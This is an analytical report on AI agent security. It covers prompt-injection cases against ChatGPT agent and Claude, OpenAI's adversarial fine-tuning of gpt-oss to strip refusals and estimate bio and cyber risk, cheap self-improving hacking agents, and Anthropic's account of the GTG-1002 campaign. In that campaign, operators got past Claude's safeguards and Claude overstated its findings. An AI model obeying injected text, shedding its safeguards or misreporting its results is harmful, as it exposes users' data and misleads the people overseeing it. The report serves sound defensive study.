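OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection could do more damage than in its earlier products because the agent had "access to more tools simultaneously". Several choices it made at launch weakened one of the three properties. It switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not extract stored information about a user. It also limited the terminal to web requests that download images or certain datasets, such as official government statistics. Where these requests go matters because, as Willison points out, any web request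 can carry stolen data, even one that only loads an image.

At launch, connectors could only read data, so the agent had to use the browser for actions such as sending an email. On sensitive sites such as email or bank accounts, a feature called Watch Mode paused the agent if the user stopped watching. OpenAI had also trained the agent to ask for confirmation before purchases and other consequential actions.

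These measures limited the three properties but eliminated none of them. With Gmail connected, the agent could read private data, encounter untrusted content on web pages, and send information out through its browser. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to choose a restaurant after checking their calendar and recent emails. A malicious comment on a web page then tells the agent to fetch a password-reset code from Gmail and send it to another site. OpenAI advised users to enable only the apps they needed for a task.

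A 2026 demonstration against Claude shows how useful it can be to switch memory off. Claude's chat product had memories of past conversations and a tool for opening web pages. To prevent leaks, Anthropic limited the tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with an exception for links found on pages the tool had already opened. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Ayush Paul used this exception to extract data. He built a site that led Claude through a series of links, and the links Claude chose revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the problem by blocking such links.

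### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and its actions should require human approval or another reliable check.

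The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers agents that can do serious harm without sending any data out, such as by deleting files or making payments. Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions during a task. For example, it may first search the web without access to private data and then open internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate for the rest of the session.

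A reviewer has to apply the rule to the whole set of tools. A calendar connector gives an agent private data and, because strangers can send invitations, untrusted content. A browser gives it untrusted content and a way to send data out. Each tool provides only two of the three properties, so a reviewer who checked them separately would approve both, but an agent with both tools has all three. Unlike most capability combinations, a reviewer can see this one in a list of permissions before anyone runs the model.

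Memory weakens a rule that applies to one session at a time, because an attacker's instruction that enters memory today can affect a session next week that reads no untrusted content. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* recommends for this reason that teams turn memory off if they don't need it. Stored text from an earlier session should therefore count as untrusted unless all its sources were trustworthy.

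Human approval, which Meta relies on when an agent needs all three properties, is also less reliable than it sounds. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid developers by replacing one permission request in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker, auto mode, would have stopped 89% of the same actions. People approve many routine requests while coding, and they may be more careful with a single request to pay or send an email. Meta itself cautions that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

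### Which limits did not last

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it might revisit the limits on memory, the terminal and unsupervised browsing. It did not announce lifting them in ChatGPT agent, but it has since withdrawn that product and replaced it with ChatGPT Work, released on 9 July 2026. Most of the limits are missing or looser in Work.

| ChatGPT agent at launch, July 2025 | ChatGPT Work by autumn 2026 |
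|---|---|
| Memory switched off | A profile of the user at the start of each task, and a tool that searches past conversations |
| Terminal could download only images and certain datasets | Code runs with open internet access |
| Connectors could only read | Some plugins can send messages or change calendar events |
| User had to watch the agent on sensitive signed-in sites | User can leave while the agent works on some signed-in sites |
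| User started a task or set a schedule | A new Gmail message can also start a task |

Shlok (2026), in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, reconstructed how memory works by questioning and examining the product. The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes the internet access and adds that OpenAI had not explained how Work defends against prompt injection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe the other changes. OpenAI kept some checks, and Work still asks users to confirm consequential actions such as payments.

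At launch, Work's browser could use only public websites. In the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a user complained that it could open LinkedIn but could not get past the login page. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI added support for signed-in websites, which customers had asked for. On the same day, it let Plus and Pro users create tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives. A stranger who knows the user's email address can therefore send text that the agent will read, possibly while the user is away.

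The product's models also changed. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, lists GPT-5.1 as an available model, so someone could use ChatGPT agent with a model that the July 2025 results did not cover.

Users can also restore a missing property without an update from the developer. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, makes it easy to combine tools from different suppliers. Willison notes that suppliers usually fix a leak in their own product quickly once someone reports it, but they cannot fix a combination a customer has assembled. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* warns administrators who add their own tools to watch for prompt injection, accidental data loss and malicious tools.

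### Are better models enough?

The strongest argument for relaxing the limits is that newer models resist prompt injection much better than the agent did in 2025. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* reports that in June 2026 about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. The following month, a testing company made 720 prompt injection attempts, based on 72 scenarios, against newer Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, and all failed.

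If those attempts were independent, they would be good evidence that fewer than about 0.4% of similar attacks succeed. They do not rule out a new kind of attack, and one appeared within weeks. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, got Claude Code with Opus 5 to unpack a downloaded archive and run code that loaded a malicious file hidden inside it, and the attack worked 80% of the time. A reader pointed out to Willison that this was not really prompt injection, since the model never followed a stranger's instruction. A model could therefore resist every injected instruction and still run an attacker's program.

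Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in an isolated environment where they have limited network access and cannot reach passwords or keys. These controls remove permissions, so they still work when the model makes a mistake. OpenAI has a similar setting called Lockdown Mode, which it began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests, but malicious text can still reach the model. OpenAI's security chief said it was meant for people at higher risk, because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison takes the setting's existence as a sign that ChatGPT's defaults do not reliably stop a determined attacker. Most users will keep those defaults, which allow the system to have all three properties at once.

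## An open-weight model fine-tuned to find its worst case

OpenAI could tighten or loosen the limits on ChatGPT agent because the product ran on its own servers. On 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after launching ChatGPT agent, it released gpt-oss-120b, which it could not control in this way. Anyone could download the model's parameters, train away its refusals, connect it to a browser and share the result. Tests of the released version alone would have been a poor guide to what people could turn it into.

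Before releasing the model, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned it as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could in biology and in cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. They call the method malicious fine-tuning, and others call it adversarial fine-tuning.

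### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. The attacker's budget was therefore of the same order as the cost of that run, so the attacker mainly lacked the expertise to repeat it.

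The fine-tuning used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little or no decline in the model's general science scores.

For biology, the researchers then trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned. They used public biology question sets, OpenAI's own expert-written data and the browsing tasks from deep research. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

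For cybersecurity, the researchers gave the model a terminal with hacking tools and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The model also had a browser, with published solutions blocked.

### Biology scores before and after

OpenAI had used the same tests of tacit knowledge and protocol errors for ChatGPT agent. The long-form questions cover the stages of creating a biological threat. All figures are percentages.

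| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | Protocol errors | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before fine-tuning | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, browsing, extra biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
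| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 63 to 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Removing refusals made the largest difference, raising the long-form score from zero to 62.5% without any new biology training. Browsing added 8.4 points on the tacit knowledge test. The extra biology training then added 0.3 points on that test and 1 to 5 points on the others.

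These steps don't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of tools, because the extra biology training always came with a browser. This hardly matters for estimating a worst case, since an attacker can use both, but it matters for predicting whether a better browser or better data would raise the scores further.

Wallace and colleagues also used more compute at test time by running many copies of the model on the same question and taking the most common answer, but accuracy on the tacit-knowledge test did not improve.

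Wallace and colleagues also looked at whether removing biology data from pre-training had weakened the model. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, and the two models did about equally well on biology. Unlike the much stricter filtering by O'Brien and colleagues, OpenAI's filtering seems to have had little effect. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by restoring the missing data, though they acknowledge that they did not try further pre-training.

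### Why the cybersecurity training did so little

The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level challenges, which the researchers had kept out of training. The difference was within the margin of error, and the model remained three points below o3. In five simulated networks, where an agent has to chain several attack steps, every model scored zero without hints.

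Browsing and the removal of refusals had helped in biology but did little for the cyber tasks. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals changed nothing. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches too early.

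Wallace and colleagues also tried imitating the successful attempts of a stronger model, and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next actions. Neither added more than four points. They then estimated how far an attacker could get simply by trying again. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, they modelled the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

When α is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower α means the model tends to repeat its failures. With a p of 0.2, for example, reaching a 75% chance takes 7 attempts if α is 1 but 39 if α is 0.5. Fitting the formula to the model's results gave an estimate of 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

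### The argument for release

OpenAI's case rests on three premises:

1. Even after fine-tuning, gpt-oss stayed below o3.
2. o3 was below the "High" threshold.
3. Other open-weight models were already nearly as capable in biology.

The first two imply that the worst version of gpt-oss was also below High, which is a claim about absolute risk. The third supports a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If an attacker can download something almost as good elsewhere, withholding gpt-oss prevents little harm and loses the benefits of an open model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release it.

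### Could someone else get past o3?

The first premise holds on OpenAI's own biology tests, but the margin varies widely. The fine-tuned model was 11 points behind o3 on protocol errors, 6.5 behind on TroubleshootingBench, and only half a point behind on the long-form questions. On tacit knowledge, the paper's text puts it one point ahead, but the published scores put it 1.2 points behind, as does *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). On four further biology tests run by SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average, though SecureBio judged o3 more reliable and thorough overall. So gpt-oss stayed below o3 mostly because it was weaker at fixing failed laboratory work.

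Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best training methods and datasets that a novice could not have assembled, so an outsider might have got weaker results. In remarks quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Wallace called the result a rough "upper bound" on harm from adversaries. That may well be true for most attackers in August 2025, but the result is only a lower bound on what the model's parameters could support, because nobody can rule out a better training run.

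Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may not have reached the model's worst case. Their training sets were fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents had only basic tools, without specialised programs or subagents. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that fine-tuning is only one way to modify a model. Others include merging it with another model or editing its parameters directly, and a safeguard that withstands one method can fail against another.

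METR (2025) and two other outside reviewers reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. Some of the changes were substantial, such as adding training data on protocol errors and replacing a contaminated version of the protocol test that had made models look better than they were. However, OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. It also declined to have the model choose among several candidate answers throughout the tests, because it expected little extra gain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account.

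The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for honest purposes and publishes the new parameters. Anyone could then start from the improved version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about safeguards, which one skilled team can remove and then share the result with people who could not have removed them. What attackers can do therefore depends much more on the skill of the best team willing to publish its work than on the skill of a typical attacker.

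### How far below High was o3?

In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged its best released models to be well below High at the time, and the zero scores in the simulated networks fit that judgement. The second premise is weaker in biology. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert comparison on three of four biology tests, every test except the one on protocol errors. On TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added during this study, o3 missed the expert threshold by 4.2 points, or about two questions out of 52.

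OpenAI had also just treated ChatGPT agent as High, as a precaution against several small improvements adding up. It could have applied the same reasoning to gpt-oss, which outsiders could keep improving indefinitely. The weak protocol scores are a reasonable basis for treating the two differently, but they leave little margin for error in a decision that OpenAI could not reverse.

Outsiders can't check how narrow the margin was, because OpenAI has not published the scores at which it would rate a model High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said that it had registered thresholds in advance within the company, but it did not share them. One reviewer had recommended dropping the protocol test because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI said it kept the test because it measured something the others missed.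 That is a fair reason, but it also means that much of the conclusion depends on a test with acknowledged flaws.

Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open-weight models in any case. A developer that hosts its model can reduce the risk through monitoring and account bans, but the developer of an open-weight model has to judge it by the most a well-resourced outsider could make it do. On this view, showing that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 would not have been enough, since OpenAI could monitor o3 and withdraw it.

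### Nearly as capable as what?

The scores mostly support the third premise. Kimi K2 scored within about a point of the fine-tuned model on tacit knowledge, and all three open-weight rivals matched it on the long-form questions, allowing for noise. But on TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss clearly outscored all three even before fine-tuning.

OpenAI had not fine-tuned these rival models or given them a browser, so the table probably understates what an attacker could do with them. The real gap between them and OpenAI's model was therefore probably smaller than the measured one, which strengthens the case for release. But nobody had measured the rival models' worst case, and if one of them was already dangerous, a small gap would not show that OpenAI's model was safe.

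Models with similar scores can also differ in practical use. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which makes it cheap to use and modify. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge ignoring such differences, including how easy each model is to fine-tune and how often it makes things up.

The most serious problem appears when every developer reasons this way. Suppose a score of 60 marks danger, the best open-weight model scores 45, and developers consider a release acceptable if it scores no more than 3 points above the best open-weight model then available. Successive releases could score 48, 51, 54, 57 and 60, so the fifth would reach the dangerous level even though every developer followed the rule. If each release were compared with the original 45 instead, the second would already exceed the limit.

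Something like this happened on a small scale during OpenAI's study. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model scored 3 to 5 points higher than a product that apparently combined R1 with browsing. After Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI could say that gpt-oss, which had not changed, barely improved on the models available.

Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing whether many small increases have added up to a large one. Developers can use a marginal comparison to estimate how much harm one release will add, but not to decide how much total harm is acceptable.

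### When the tools improve

Better tools affect the premises differently. A new scaffold or search tool that helps all open-weight models equally doesn't change how they compare, so the third premise can still hold, but the tool can raise all of them above a fixed danger level. Tools also may not help all models equally, because a model that is better at using them gains more.

The cybersecurity result looks the most likely to become outdated. Most of the failures came from poor time management and tool use, which developers have since worked hard to improve through training. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a 2026 OpenAI model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, and it found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems. That model is much stronger than gpt-oss, so its results do not show that anyone could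 train gpt-oss to do the same. But "below o3" no longer describes the leading models, and a developer releasing parameters in late 2026 would need a new standard for comparison.

The marginal-risk argument has probably grown stronger for gpt-oss itself, because much better open-weight models are now available and an attacker has less reason to choose this one.

### Few developers have repeated the test

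Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October 2025, one from each organisation. They included models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Z.AI. Only OpenAI reported tampering with its model to test it, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with a published pre-release fine-tuning test. They caution that developers may have run tests without reporting them.

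There is little public evidence that later developers have followed OpenAI's example, although the idea has gained support. In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It treats worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before releasing parameters. It also describes Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the parameters only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not say whether those evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning.

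Open-weight models have stayed close behind closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the gap at 6 to 12 months, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* states that it has narrowed considerably.

A gap this small makes OpenAI's argument harder to reuse. OpenAI began treating a closed model as High in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models also follow closed ones by a year or less in biology, the best of them had probably reached a similar level by the summer of 2026. This inference is rough, because general benchmarks are an imperfect guide to biology. A developer whose model had reached that level could no longer argue that it was below High, and would have only the marginal argument left.

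### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Customers can also fine-tune some closed models through the developer's interface. They upload training data and can use the resulting model, but its parameters stay on the provider's servers. Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) listed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku among these models.

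This does not make fine-tuning safe. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used such interfaces to override a hosted model's safeguards, and an attacker can disguise harmful training data. But the provider has a chance to notice the misuse. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI auditor that examines the training data, questions the model before and after fine-tuning, and rates the risk from 0 to 10. The provider can then close the account or refuse to run the model.

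OpenAI can also correct its mistakes in models it hosts. In April 2025, it found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with copies of gpt-oss-120b that users have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads of that model a month.

A developer planning an open release can use this difference to improve its worst-case test. Casper and colleagues suggest first offering the model through a fine-tuning interface, with few restrictions on the training data, to see what outsiders do with it. Customers may try data and methods the developer's team did not think of. If a customer produces something dangerous, the developer can still shut it down and keep the parameters private.

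## Cyber agents improved after release

When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to see how dangerous it could become, the model got only slightly better at hacking. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker with far fewer resources: a free model, a few hours of rented computing time and no outside help. The researchers raised an agent's success rate on beginner-level hacking tasks by more than 40% for less than $36. In the same year, real attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools and, according to Anthropic, used them to break into several organisations.

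### Five improvements on a small budget

Wei and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, in a published scaffold for capture-the-flag challenges. Their main test was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a competition for high-school students. They dropped 10 broken tasks, set aside 54 for the agent to practise on and tested it on the other 36. In a single attempt with up to 20 rounds of commands, the agent solved 58% of the test tasks on average.

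The imagined attacker had no stronger model to learn from, so every improvement had to come from the agent's own attempts. Wei and colleagues tried five:

- The agent starts the same task again from the beginning until it succeeds or the budget runs out.
- The agent gets more rounds of commands within one attempt.
- After each failure, the model reads the record of what it did and writes advice for its next attempt, with one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try.
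- The researchers fine-tune the model on records of its own successes at the practice tasks.
- The model rewrites part of its own scaffold, such as how it plans and chooses between options, and tries each version on the practice tasks.

The compute budget was eight hours on one H100 data-centre GPU. Having the model write advice after each failure worked best. This takes only one extra call to the model per attempt. The budget covered at most 15 such attempts, compared with 33 plain repeats, but the agent used them more efficiently. Extending a single attempt stopped helping after 40 rounds, and the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

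Fine-tuning on 33 successful records improved results on tasks the model had not practised. Training for twice as long made the model's attempts more alike, so retrying helped less. The model also found better scaffolds for itself, but their quality varied widely between versions.

A 40% relative improvement on 58% means a success rate of at least 81%, or about 29 of the 36 tasks instead of 21. However, the 58% is for a single attempt, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Wei and colleagues estimated the effect of plain repetition from n runs of each task, of which c succeeded. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

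1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 3 of 12 runs succeed, the score is 25% for one attempt and 84% for five, with no change to the agent.

Much of the 40% gain therefore comes from repeated attempts. It is a reasonable estimate of what an attacker can achieve when retrying is easy, but it doesn't mean that each attempt became 40% better. Wei and colleagues also chose each method's best setting using the test tasks, which probably inflates the results a little, and solving one more or one fewer task changes the score by almost three points. OpenAI measured its smaller gain by comparing gpt-oss before and after training on professional-level challenges, so the two results don't conflict.

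### When an attacker can start again

Retrying only works if the attacker can return to the starting point. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can attack a copy on their own computer and restore it after each failure. Wei and colleagues call this a non-stateful environment. In a stateful environment, the effects of each attempt persist. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, or defenders may notice the first failure and block the attacker.

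In the stateful case, Wei and colleagues counted only the first attempt. This rules out repeated attempts and learning from failures on the target, the two ways to improve that need the least computing. The attacker can still allow longer attempts or prepare in advance, but preparation takes more computing time. Fine-tuning alone used 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours, including the time to collect the records and test the result. The largest gains within the eight GPU-hours were in environments that reset.

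An attacker can partly get around this limit by building a copy of the target's systems and practising on it. Attacking many organisations also helps, since a failure at one doesn't necessarily warn the next. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of breaching each of 30 targets, the chance of breaching at least one would be 96%.

Wei and colleagues recommend that testers add attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and that testers show it has stopped. They reviewed seven earlier evaluations and found that most allowed several attempts, with up to 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None let the model learn from its failures, trained it on its successes or had it rewrite its scaffold. In autumn 2025, Anthropic similarly wrote that running a test many times better captures how a motivated attacker behaves.

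### Why a clear sign of success helps

Most of these improvements depend on knowing which attempts worked. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent submits the hidden text and the scaffold checks it automatically. The attacker then knows when to stop retrying, which records to use for training and which version of the scaffold to keep. Without such a check, someone would have to read and judge every record, or risk training the model on its mistakes.

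Many real attacks have a similar check, because a decrypted message is readable and a stolen password either opens an account or doesn't. In laboratory biology, finding out whether a procedure worked can take days and use up materials. This is one reason to expect improving agents on a small budget to be easier in cybersecurity than in some other dangerous fields.

Wei and colleagues say that attackers can check perfectly whether a cybersecurity task has succeeded. That is true when the task is to find a hidden flag, but less so in espionage, where the attacker also needs to know whether a stolen document is worth having. Wei and colleagues add that attackers have a strong financial incentive to continue. Ransomware alone brings in more than a billion dollars a year, so eight GPU-hours is a very small budget for a successful criminal group.

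### How a simple agent overturned low scores

Results on InterCode CTF had already shown that testers can easily underestimate a model. *InterCode* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, noted that people and agents can rarely solve a CTF challenge in one try. Yet the original scaffold allowed only ten actions, kept only the last five in view and cut each output to 500 characters. Google DeepMind's low result in 2024 suggested that models had little ability to exploit security flaws.

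Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, then solved nearly the whole benchmark with well-known methods.

| Date | Model and scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, in an early scaffold | 40 of 100 |
| March 2024 | Gemini 1.0, tested by Google DeepMind | 24 of 81 |
| September 2024 | EnIGMA, a scaffold with special interactive tools | 72 of 100 |
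| December 2024 | GPT-4o with plans from o1-preview, in a ReAct scaffold, five attempts | 81 of 85 |

Turtayev and colleagues first fixed practical problems by letting the agent see everything it had done, installing programs it had tried to use and making its replies follow the required format. With the basic scaffold, GPT-4o had solved 26 of the 85 tasks (31%) in a single attempt. After these fixes and a switch to ReAct, it solved 83%. Adding a plan from the stronger o1-preview, more turns and repeated attempts raised the total to 81 tasks (95%). A more elaborate scaffold that explored several branches at once did no better.

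No single addition explains the result. When Turtayev and colleagues undid one change at a time, the agent solved 2 to 10 fewer tasks. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini caused the largest drop, and removing the help with formatting lowered the total by 8. Skipping the plan or leaving out the extra programs lowered it by only 3 each.

The figures in the table are not strictly comparable, because the models also improved and the researchers excluded different tasks. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, mostly because those tasks relied on websites that no longer worked. If all 15 counted as failures, their agent's score would be 81 of 100, still higher than EnIGMA's.

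The challenges were also public, and the models had probably seen some of the answers in training. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those may have been easy to guess. Memorised answers would have helped the low-scoring versions too, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

### Harder tests in 2026

Turtayev and colleagues suggested moving to harder challenges, but some of the replacements have also become too easy. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had solved 22 of 39 challenges from Cybench, a set taken from four hacking competitions, when given 30 attempts at each. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites a score of 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 with one attempt per challenge.

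Newer tests are closer to real attacks. In CyberGym, the agent must trigger a known flaw in real software. ExploitBench and ExploitGym require a complete working attack. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training hacking models, uses the last two to probe its models' limits and relies on CyberGym and capture-the-flag sets for numerical comparisons.

Other testers use simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute moved from chat questions to capture-the-flag challenges and then to multi-step attack simulations. Some ranges now also have AI defenders, which can change the network during an attack.

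Scores on these tests still depend on the scaffold. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* notes that Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher on CyberGym in Anthropic's runs than in the benchmark's own paper, and suggests that better scaffolding and looser token limits explain the difference. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviewed published results and found that, on every benchmark, putting a model in an agent scaffold made more difference than moving to the next model generation. The small differences Liu and Han measured between coding scaffolds are consistent with this, because their comparison gave every model a command line.

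An old benchmark can still be informative if testers examine how models solved its tasks. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers had an AI judge compare pairs of records, using only tasks that models had solved. They used these comparisons to predict how well new models would do on harder tasks, with about a fifth of the error they got from the saturated scores alone. In cybersecurity, hiding the models' tool use from the judge roughly quadrupled the error. The method can fail with a new kind of model, and it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

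### The campaign Anthropic disclosed

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and banned the accounts and notified victims over the next ten days. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

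The operators ran Claude Code on a computer set up for security testing. They used the Model Context Protocol to connect Claude to a browser, network scanners, password crackers and other programs, most of which anyone can download. Anthropic found that the group mainly wrote code to connect these parts and built little new attack software. The operators also got past Claude's safeguards.

The scaffold tracked what the agents had found, moved the operation from one phase to the next and let it resume after a break of hours or days. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as starting an attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that each operation needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

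Anthropic also estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work, so the human share of the time was between 1% and 14%. Anthropic has not published a calculation for the overall figure. A share of the work is also a poor measure of importance, because choosing a target may take only a minute even though everything else depends on it.

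Anthropic first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second, which is still much faster than a person can work.

### Intelligence, agency and tools

Anthropic says every phase of the attack depended on three recent developments, which it calls intelligence, agency and tools. Intelligence means that models can follow complex instructions and write good code. Agency means that they can work in a loop, choosing and taking one action after another with little human input. Tools let them search the web, scan a network or test a password.

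This would make the campaign a clear case of a capability combination. Without tools, Claude could only have given advice. With no agency, it would have needed an operator to issue every command, and a model that could not write or understand code would have made little use of the scanners. But nobody ran the campaign with one part missing, so the claim is an interpretation. It also fits the first phase poorly, because people chose the targets and, according to Anthropic's full report, the AI played only a minimal role.

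Anthropic's test of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, in a simulated network provides more direct evidence. With a command line and standard security programs, the model searched its own computer, concluded that the environment was too restricted and gave up without finding the target network. The same model found the target computers when it had Incalmo, a toolkit that lets a model carry out a whole step, such as scanning a network, with a single command. This is one example and not a measured success rate, but only the tools had changed.

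*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later compared GTG-1002 with other attackers. It matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. A typical account used 16 techniques, while GTG-1002 used 30. Dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk used about as many, and some low-risk accounts used more. Yet GTG-1002 was the most dangerous group in the data, with the maximum risk score of 100.

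Guru and colleagues attribute this to the way its scaffold linked the techniques. A risk score of 100 is weak evidence for that explanation, because Anthropic designed the score and its investigators supplied part of it. But the number of techniques doesn't depend on the score, and anyone who had checked the techniques one by one would have seen nothing unusual about this group.

### Errors and outside doubts

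Claude often exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important secret, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Wei and colleagues' agent could not mislead anyone this way because a program checked every flag. In a real operation, an attacker can quickly test a password, but judging the value of a document usually takes a person who knows what to look for.

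It is also hard to say how much Claude added, because only a handful of about 30 attempts succeeded. A state-sponsored group can break into organisations without AI, and Anthropic has no figure for how many of these targets the group would have reached on its own. The clearest gain was probably that a few people could run more operations at once.

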